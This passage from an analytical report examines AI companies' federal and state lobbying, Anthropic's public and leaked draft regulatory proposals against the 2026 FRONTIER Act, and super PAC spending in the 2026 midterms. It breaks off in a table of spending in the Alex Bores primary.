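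Anthropic opposed the ban. Amodei argued that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave nobody overseeing it, and asked for a national transparency standard instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports his observation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies though no federal law required it. His standard would therefore have required very little more of those three, but the ban would have required nothing, so Anthropic was arguing for the more demanding option.

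The ban is hard to reconcile with the entrenchment claim. It imposed no requirements that small firms might fail to meet, so it would not have protected anyone from competition. The largest companies lobbied for it anyway, as an industry would if it expected regulation to hurt it.

Republicans soon revived the idea, and House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the plan depended on judges or Congress.

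The order also directed Sacks to help prepare a proposal for Congress. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a critique of the White House framework that followed, argues that the proposal's main purpose was to eliminate the California and New York safety laws, and that it offered nothing in their place. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that suited it, but most AI companies were better served by the absence of rules that the administration he advised was offering.

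### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft Great American AI Act, the first serious attempt to trade preemption for federal safety rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have published safety plans and hired outside auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a federal official would license these auditors, who would inspect each company twice a year and be required to report any imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors.

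Safety groups liked the bill's audits but disliked its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call (2026) that overriding the states would be a "generational mistake" because the bill would turn existing minimum standards into a maximum. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because its preemption was so sweeping. Industry favoured the preemption, but Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

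In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the safety provisions, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and divides them into three tiers. All must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers in the second tier, which had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those in the top tier, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department.

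The tiers put the heaviest costs on the companies that can most easily bear them. The department may raise the size thresholds but not lower them, which addresses the fear that a law written for large companies will gradually extend to startups. The bill is tougher on the companies it does cover. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can order its developer to stop training, selling or using it. Defying an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

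The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The list is shorter than the June draft's, but the override has no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation assessed the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still pending there. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

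A Senate bill did not get that far. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement between the three senators on hold. If Punchbowl's anonymous sources were right, Anthropic had a great deal of influence over federal law. Testing either accusation would require knowing whether the company thought the bill too strong or too weak, which the report does not say.

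### What Amodei asked for in June

Amodei set out his own proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws when the dangers were still unclear, but that disclosure was no longer enough, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify as safe before airlines can fly them.

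Under his plan, outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research and so worsens the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations "authorized and inspected by the government". The government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei welcomed an executive order by Trump as a small step towards a larger role for government, but wrote that Anthropic's proposal went further.

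Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title, would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each offence. Under the proposal, Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework.

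The fines in Anthropic's framework would have hurt the company more than those in the House bill. The House bill's penalty of $1 million a day would come to about 0.6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over a full year, whereas the framework's fines were set as a share of revenue and would grow with the company. The framework's spending test is also less generous to newcomers. A company with no sales that spent more than $1 billion on research, as a well-funded rival like Safe Superintelligence might, would be exempt from the second tier of the House bill until it had earned $50 million, but Anthropic's framework would cover it at once. There is a safety reason for this, since a model without customers is no less dangerous, but it is also the only part of the June proposal that would reach the newcomers an incumbent should fear most.

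Open-weight developers had another reason to worry, since they could not obey an order to reverse a release. Amodei's demand that companies protect their model weights also makes little sense for a company that publishes them, but the House bill avoids this problem by requiring protection only for "nonpublic" weights.

### What the leaked draft contained

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill is some of the best evidence of what the company wanted, because it records what Anthropic asked for in private. Under the sincere-belief account, a company should back the same costly rules in private as in public.

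The table compares Anthropic's draft bill with the June proposals and the FRONTIER Act. The entries for the draft come from *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| Subject | Anthropic's June proposals | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
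| Outside evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence; they must be independent of the industry | They register with Commerce and certify themselves; no licence |
| Who can block a model | The government, in the light of an outside assessment | The Commerce Secretary, by order; courts review final orders afterwards | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
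| Grounds for blocking | Significant risk of catastrophe from any of the four dangers | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, an escaped model or a cyberattack |
| State laws | Override only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Override on the same subjects; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
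| Later changes | Be ready to go further as new dangers appear | Commerce sets minimum standards for safety plans and reviews them yearly | Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Anthropic's draft contradicts Amodei's essay on evaluators. Amodei had proposed testers who worked to government standards, but his company's bill would not let the government set any. Under both the draft and the FRONTIER Act, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act, however, would license evaluators, and one that was too lenient could lose its licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

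Blocking a model would also have been much harder. Commerce would have had to make its case to a judge who owed no deference to the department or the evaluators, and who had to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

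The FRONTIER Act would reverse the order by letting the Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days before any judge could review the decision, except on constitutional grounds. If the model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue, a 45-day suspension would cost the company about $4 billion at its August 2026 revenue rate. Anthropic therefore had a large financial reason to prefer that a court decide first.

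It also had a political reason. The Commerce Secretary can be fired by a president whose advisers had spent a year attacking Anthropic, and Amodei's essay had already called for protection against political favouritism, which a judge would provide. But protection against a hostile official does not require unlicensed evaluators, and it does not explain why the court should disregard the findings of independent ones.

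The draft's override of state law also contradicted Anthropic's earlier position. The company had written in June that Congress should not override the states without a federal law as strong as its framework, but by October it was offering lawmakers a weaker bill that included the override.

Parts of the draft were stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, who otherwise condemned the draft, praised its rules on company security and its provisions for models that escape containment and for AI that automates AI research. Those duties would also have applied to Anthropic, so the draft did not only benefit the company that wrote it.

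### A leader, a follower and an open-weight developer

| Clause in the draft | Leader, such as Anthropic | Follower just behind it | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators certify themselves | Chooses its own inspector; the money saved is trivial | Saves more, relative to its revenue | Saves too, but no evaluator can follow the copies other people modify |
| Only a court can block a model | Gains most, because its models are the likeliest targets | Gains once it reaches the frontier, but has less to spend on lawyers | Gains a lot, since copies may spread before a judge rules |
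| Federal law overrides state laws | Avoids stricter laws that states might pass later | Avoids duplicate paperwork | No state could stop its release on grounds of catastrophe |

None of the three clauses raises a rival's costs. Each one helps every developer, though the second helps the companies with the most powerful models most. A firm trying to shut out competitors would have asked for expensive licensed audits and low thresholds. It would have had no reason to stop states from suspending its rivals' models, yet the clause on suspensions would have protected Meta's open models as much as Claude.

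The FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic did not write, is harder on open models. Its emergency orders apply to modified versions of a blocked model and to new models trained largely on that model's outputs. The orders bind the original developer and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with it. A startup running its own downloaded copy might fall outside that wording, but it would probably want a lawyer's opinion before relying on that reading.

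So the leaked draft supports the other kind of capture, in which companies weaken the rules meant for them. It is also the clearest support so far for Carney's version of the charge, that big business is the source of the regulations, because a company did write a bill and give it to lawmakers. But the bill was lenient and, judging by the three clauses, lenient to everyone.

### Too weak, or a barrier?

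Safety advocates made nearly all the detailed criticism. Hashim thought the draft showed business interests winning out over safety concerns and came at a bad time. Several companies had reported AI agents misbehaving over the summer, and stricter state laws were on the way, so a weak federal law might have closed off better ones. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding the states should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

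Critics on the right kept to the older charge. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei wanted Congress to impose "his own proposed regulations on all frontier AI companies", and that the idea had been received coolly outside Anthropic. Sacks had complained in August that models would queue for approval as drivers do for licences. That complaint has some force against the June essay, with its tests and its comparison to aircraft, but little against the October draft, under which a developer could release a model unless a judge stopped it. People who accuse Anthropic of using regulation to keep out competitors have to explain why the private October draft was easier on rivals than the public June essay.

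They could answer that Anthropic was being realistic. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that wanted some federal law, whatever its reason, might start with one that could pass. But negotiators usually open by asking for more than they expect to get. Anthropic opened by asking for less than it had publicly demanded and less than what two members of Congress had already proposed, which is hard to explain as a tactic if the company wanted the stronger version.

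Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and the company would rewrite it. He wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said the damage threshold came from California law and the government needed a meaningful legal test before halting a model. Some members of Congress, he said, had deep reservations about a bill that put no limit on state or federal regulation.

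Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted the reply at length and rejected most of it. He argued that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. He thought it already did this in practice, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but in "a terrible ad hoc fashion". Cimino promised new wording only on preemption and offered further discussion on the other points.

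On 7 December, Amodei said that congressional offices had asked for the text of the draft bill, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read it himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, the draft is weaker evidence of what Amodei believes, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists, who deal with lawmakers, were prepared to ask for.

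In the same post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded that the preemption clause was too broad. He promised to support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and federal rules that act mainly as a floor for the states. A federal floor would leave California and New York free to pass stricter rules, an arrangement that most of Anthropic's large competitors have spent two years trying to prevent. No revised draft had become public by 8 December.

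## Federal lobbying reports, 2023 to 2026

The leak of Anthropic's draft bill let outsiders read what one company had asked Congress for. Most such requests stay private, and their main public trace is the quarterly report that lobbying firms and companies with in-house lobbyists must file.

### What a report contains

Each quarter, a filer reports its total lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and picks codes for the broad subjects it lobbied on, such as defence or copyright. For each code, it describes the issues in its own words, lists the parts of government it contacted, and names its lobbyists and any senior government jobs they have held. Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1,560,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and named seven lobbyists. One had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate, and another had left a House member's staff that January.

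Filers do not have to divide their total spending among subjects, so a company that lists children's safety, taxes and AI may have spent nearly everything or nearly nothing on AI. Filers also choose how much detail to give. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists 14 bills, while OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists $890,000, four lobbyists and no bills. During that quarter, Trump signed his order against state AI laws, and OpenAI, which wanted such laws overridden, lobbied the White House. But its report describes the subjects only as AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy.

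Federal lobbying reports don't include which side a client took, so opponents can look alike. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), both Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied on export controls in early 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants looser ones, so part of the companies' spending went to opposite sides of the issue. Colorado and Iowa require lobbyists to declare whether they support or oppose each bill, but Congress does not.

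### Who spends the most

The two companies best known for warning of AI catastrophe spend much less on lobbying than the older technology companies. The spending figures below come from the companies' filings, as reported by Axios in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and, for Microsoft, Digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The last column comes from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen.

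| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | Lobbyists on AI issues in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1m in Q1, $5.99m in Q2, $5.9m in Q3 | 55 |
| Amazon | $4.4m in Q1 | 48 |
| Google | $2.9m in Q1, $3.57m in Q2 | 45 |
| Microsoft | About $5m in the first half, $2.69m of it in Q2 | 63 |
| Anthropic | $1.56m in Q1, $1.97m in Q2 | 28 or fewer |
| Nvidia | $1.25m in Q2 | 28 |
| OpenAI | $1.02m in Q1, $1.2m in Q2 | 28 or fewer |

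Meta and Amazon together spent $11.5 million in the first quarter, more than four times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither Meta nor Amazon is known for warning of catastrophe, and Meta fought SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU's code. But Meta also lobbied on children's online safety, privacy and energy, so its total does not show how much it spent on AI safety laws. Google and Microsoft, which had executives among the first signatories of the extinction statement, also lobby on many other issues.

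OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026), and $3.1 million in 2025. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026 alone.

Some of Anthropic's increased lobbying spending paid for defending the company against the government, though the reports do not show how much. The increase therefore cannot all be attributed to a campaign for protective rules. In the first quarter Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over what the military could do with its models, and it listed defence procurement and its "acceptable use policy" among its lobbying subjects. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which led it to take models offline. Its second-quarter report adds Commerce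 and the Treasury to the agencies it lobbied.

Adding companies' spending together creates another problem. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. That was 61 per cent more than a year earlier and 23 per cent more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. But the three companies' own reports for the second quarter add up to $4.42 million.

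POGO's third-quarter figure of $7.5 million is probably too high, most likely because POGO added what the companies' outside lobbying firms reported receiving to what the companies themselves reported spending. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, a database of the filings, warns against this because a company's own total is meant to include what it paid its firms. 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) put the same companies' third-quarter spending at nearly $6 million, which fits a count without the double entries. Spending rose on either count. POGO's total of $37 million since the start of 2024 is probably too high for the same reason.

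### Bills and public positions

The bills that companies list can at least be compared with their public statements. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills from OpenAI's early lobbying. One, the CREATE AI Act, would have given academic researchers access to computing power. OpenAI publicly endorsed it in 2024, and one of the company's lobbyists, Tony Samp, had worked for the bill's sponsor, Senator Martin Heinrich. Another, from Senator John Thune, would have required companies to certify that their riskiest systems met federal standards. The other two concerned deceptive AI in elections and the government's own use of AI.

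None of the four would have required a licence to release a model, though Altman had asked the Senate for such a requirement in 2023. This is weak evidence that he had dropped the idea, because the senators who also supported licensing had published only an outline. The Revolving Door Project (2026), which tracks corporate influence on government, notes that OpenAI backed an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and worked with the White House on it. Under the order, developers may volunteer their models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity checks before release. The voluntary scheme matched Altman's public position, since he had called mandatory approval "disastrous" a year earlier.

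Anthropic's list for the second quarter of 2026 covers children's use of chatbots, the effect of AI on jobs, military AI and chip exports. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, too late to be included, but the list also omits the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal that would make developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release. Amodei was publicly demanding mandatory tests that June, and this bill was the closest in Congress to what he wanted. Anthropic may have discussed it under its general entry for AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards", but the report does not show that the company privately supported it.

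The entries on exports fit the entrenchment claim better than the entries on safety do. Anthropic listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China, and described its interest as "export controls and distillation". Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is an inexpensive way to catch up. Rules against it would protect Anthropic from imitators, and chip controls hold back the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. But supporters usually justify both measures by citing national security and theft rather than extinction, so a company could argue for them without ever having warned of catastrophe. The chip controls that would help Anthropic would also reduce Nvidia's sales.

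### What the safety groups spend

Safety groups also lobby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund registered in September 2023, less than four months after its sister organisation published the extinction statement. The tracking site Legis1 lists two reports for the second quarter of 2026 that cover the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the field's largest donor. Each shows $110,000 in spending through the lobbying firm Kyle House Group. If the second report is not a correction of the first, the fund spent $220,000 that quarter, about 4% of what Meta spent.

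Jeffrey H. Starr signed the *Lobbying Report* (2026) that contains the plainest catastrophe warning in any of these filings. It says his group lobbied on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI used such language in its reports. Starr's group listed several bills to tighten chip controls, a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act. It also sought public money for research on keeping AI under human control. Its six lobbyists include Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and former aides to Democratic senators.

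So the groups that named a testing bill were those that would gain no sales from it. Their interests overlap with Anthropic's on exports, since both listed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips end up. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That is not literally true, since his own organisation, The Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), files lobbying reports, but the imbalance he described is large.

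### Counting lobbyists

Tanglis and O'Grady tried to measure that imbalance by counting people instead of dollars. They searched the reports filed with the House from 2020 to 2025 for references to artificial intelligence, data centres or autonomous vehicles, and for each year counted everyone who had lobbied on any of these. They found 3,570 such lobbyists in 2025, 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. The number had been flat until 2022, when it was 1,332.

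One lobbyist can work for many clients, so lobbying can also be measured by counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent covered unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, so AI safety groups must have had a smaller share.

The method undercounts AI lobbying by missing clients that write "energy infrastructure" when they mean data centres, and overstates it by giving a lobbyist who raised AI once the same weight as one who raised nothing else. Hospitals, retailers and Netflix are all among the 31 biggest employers of AI lobbyists. The count therefore shows how many industries care about AI policy, but not how many people lobby on frontier models.

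Tanglis and O'Grady go further and argue that the surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data cannot show that, because the reports do not include the positions lobbyists took, and Congress often fails to act even without lobbying. The timing of the surge also does not settle whether the warnings caused it. It began in 2023, when the warnings became prominent, but ChatGPT had appeared at the end of 2022 and would have brought lobbyists to Washington anyway.

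The table weakens one part of the claim of harm to industry, that small firms have nobody to represent them while large companies write the rules. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed SB 1047 on behalf of startups, had 42 lobbyists on AI issues, almost as many as Google. The National Venture Capital Association had another 31.

### Influence that the reports miss

Federal reports are not designed to cover state lobbying, and much of the lobbying on laws inspired by catastrophe warnings took place in Sacramento and Albany. Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, a month after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). OpenAI has since made the states the focus of its political strategy. Bordelon's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that Chris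 Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wants enough states to pass safety laws the industry can accept that they set national policy, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". If this works, OpenAI will have shaped the rules with little of the effort appearing in its federal lobbying totals.

Companies also influence policy in ways that don't legally count as lobbying. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence the government. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

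Catastrophe warnings are an obvious way to set an agenda, so the entrenchment claim could be true even if the reports disclosed no lobbying. But the experts interviewed mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Only the last resembles the entrenchment claim, and none is a rule too strict for small firms to meet. The 17 interviews cannot show how often these fears come true.

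Critics who point to AI's complexity fear that companies could also capture regulators by supplying most of the technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one form of this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They gathered public comments sent to 10 federal agencies about 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information, and had 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the sources each commenter cited, and checked its work against comments they had marked by hand.

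For comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture agencies by flooding them with information. But they measured what commenters cited, not what agencies did with it, and some earlier studies found that businesses influence final rules more than others do. A company with access to officials may also prefer to explain its technology in a meeting rather than in a public comment.

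### What the totals can test

Rising totals fit both accusations, since companies could be spending the money to pass rules or to stop them. They could also be seeking help from the government. *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تنفق ملايين الدولارات على «جماعات الضغط»* (تافي, 2026), a Financial Times article in Arabic translation, quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute as saying that the lobbying sought favourable policies as much as it resisted laws. The companies' reports mention data centres, electricity and government contracts.

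Small lobbying totals do not show that a company lacks influence. Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a Senate bill, though Meta spends three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic does. Drafting a bill for Congress also costs little. The totals are an equally poor test of sincerity. At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue rate, about 16 minutes of revenue would cover its second-quarter lobbying spending, so spending this much would be no real sacrifice whether its campaign was sincere or cynical.

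The totals are evidence against a simple version of the entrenchment claim, in which the richest companies buy safety rules together, because the biggest spender has fought those rules and the bills that companies listed are mostly about other things. Lobbying is also a small part of the industry's political spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, where supporting or opposing a candidate meant publicly taking a side.

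## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

Two rival networks did most of the AI industry's spending on candidates in 2026. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with one set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Public First started a few months later to counter it and wants stronger safeguards. Its founders are former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, who lobbies for Starr's safety group.

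The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that both accept some rules for AI. Leading the Future supported the weakened RAISE Act that Hochul signed, and Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. They differ mainly over whether states may regulate AI until then.

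### Who must name their donors

Transformer's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker of Federal Election Commission filings, shows that the super PAC network's lead committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026. Four people gave $75 million of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The only company on Transformer's list of top donors is Perplexity, an AI search firm that gave $100,000, though journalists often describe the network as OpenAI's.

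The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First has a similar pair, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, as well as a bipartisan committee called Public First PAC. Much of Public First's money comes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which American law allows to support political causes without publishing its donors' names. If the nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, so the public can't find out from the filings whose money it was. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

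| Group | Type | Publicly known donors | Must it name them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, Think Big, American Mission | Federal super PACs | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Yes |
| Build American AI, linked to Leading the Future | Nonprofit | None | No |
| Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, Defending Our Values PAC | Federal super PACs | Public First Action, Dario Amodei, employees of AI companies | Yes |
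| Public First Action | Nonprofit | Anthropic, which announced its own gifts | No |
| Making our Tomorrow | New York state committee | Meta | Yes, to the state |

Meta has its own committees. It was the only funder of Making our Tomorrow, which backed Nathaniel Hezekiah for a seat in the New York State Assembly. City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026) speculated that Meta hoped to please the congressman Hezekiah had worked for. Tallies of federal filings omit such state spending.

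While still at the White House, Sacks backed Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose. Like Public First Action, it can legally keep its donors secret.

### Why the announced totals exceed the filings

In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That is almost twice the $75.5 million in the lead committee's filings.

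Part of the difference is probably money that donors had promised but not yet paid. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its filings showed only about $50 million. In February 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million, yet the announced total rose by only about $15 million, so the earlier figure seems to have included some of that money.

Double counting cannot fully account for the rest. By the end of March the lead committee had sent $20 million to its two federal affiliates and $3 million to a state committee in Florida. Counting those transfers as new money would bring the total to only about $98 million. The remaining $40 million or so could be further pledges, money that donors gave directly to state committees, or donations to Build American AI, which does not have to report them.

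Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page run by the writer Molly White, has the best figures for the whole election cycle. It lists $80.8 million in disclosed federal fundraising by the network, of which $37.6 million went to advertisements and other direct spending for or against candidates.

Public First's announcements are just as hard to check. At the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Carson said that nongovernmental organisations had supplied $30 million before Anthropic gave anything, but he did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include the safety donors who hold Anthropic shares.

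### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic gave $20 million on 12 February 2026 and another $20 million on 21 July. Articles from the first half of the year mention only the first gift because the second had not yet been made.

The conditions on the donations are less clear. Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced the first donation that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and that the money would support public education and promote safeguards. The announcement did not mention a ban on election spending, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money as campaign funding. By early July, a spokesman for the network was saying it could not use the gift for political purposes. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second donation, it said that neither could "be used to influence the election of any candidate".

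The restriction on Anthropic's gift matters less than it seems to, because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action had raised enough from other donors to cover Jobs and Democracy PAC's $10 million without using Anthropic's gift.

In May, Amodei also donated $1 million to Public First PAC, which could spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic's executives and employees supplied much of the $3.4 million that the PAC raised that quarter. The PAC passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily in New York.

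In February Anthropic denied that it was seeking an advantage, writing that the policies were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer" and that transparency rules should cover only the companies with the most powerful models. It also said it opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, but its own draft bill contradicted that position eight months later. The donations were also small relative to the company's revenue, which at the August rate reaches $40 million in less than six hours.

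### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran in 2026 for the House seat of Jerry Nadler, a retiring Democrat whose 12th district covers much of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the 23 June primary would in practice choose its next member of Congress. In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target, and it later pledged to spend at least $10 million against him. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the group's founders had said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

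Think Big had spent $1.1 million on attacks by the time Public First joined the race in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* put outside spending in support of Bores at $5.5 million on 4 June. By the end of voting, it had reached about $19 million.

| Committee | Position | Amount | Main source of the money |
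|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.2 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million, depending on the count | Public First Action and Public First PAC |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $3.5 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $0.6 million by 4 June | Mostly one Anthropic employee |
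| Stand for New York | For Micah Lasher | $10 million | Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor |
| Nuestro PAC | Against Lasher | More than $3 million | Latino political groups, one of which had money from the fund of Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google |

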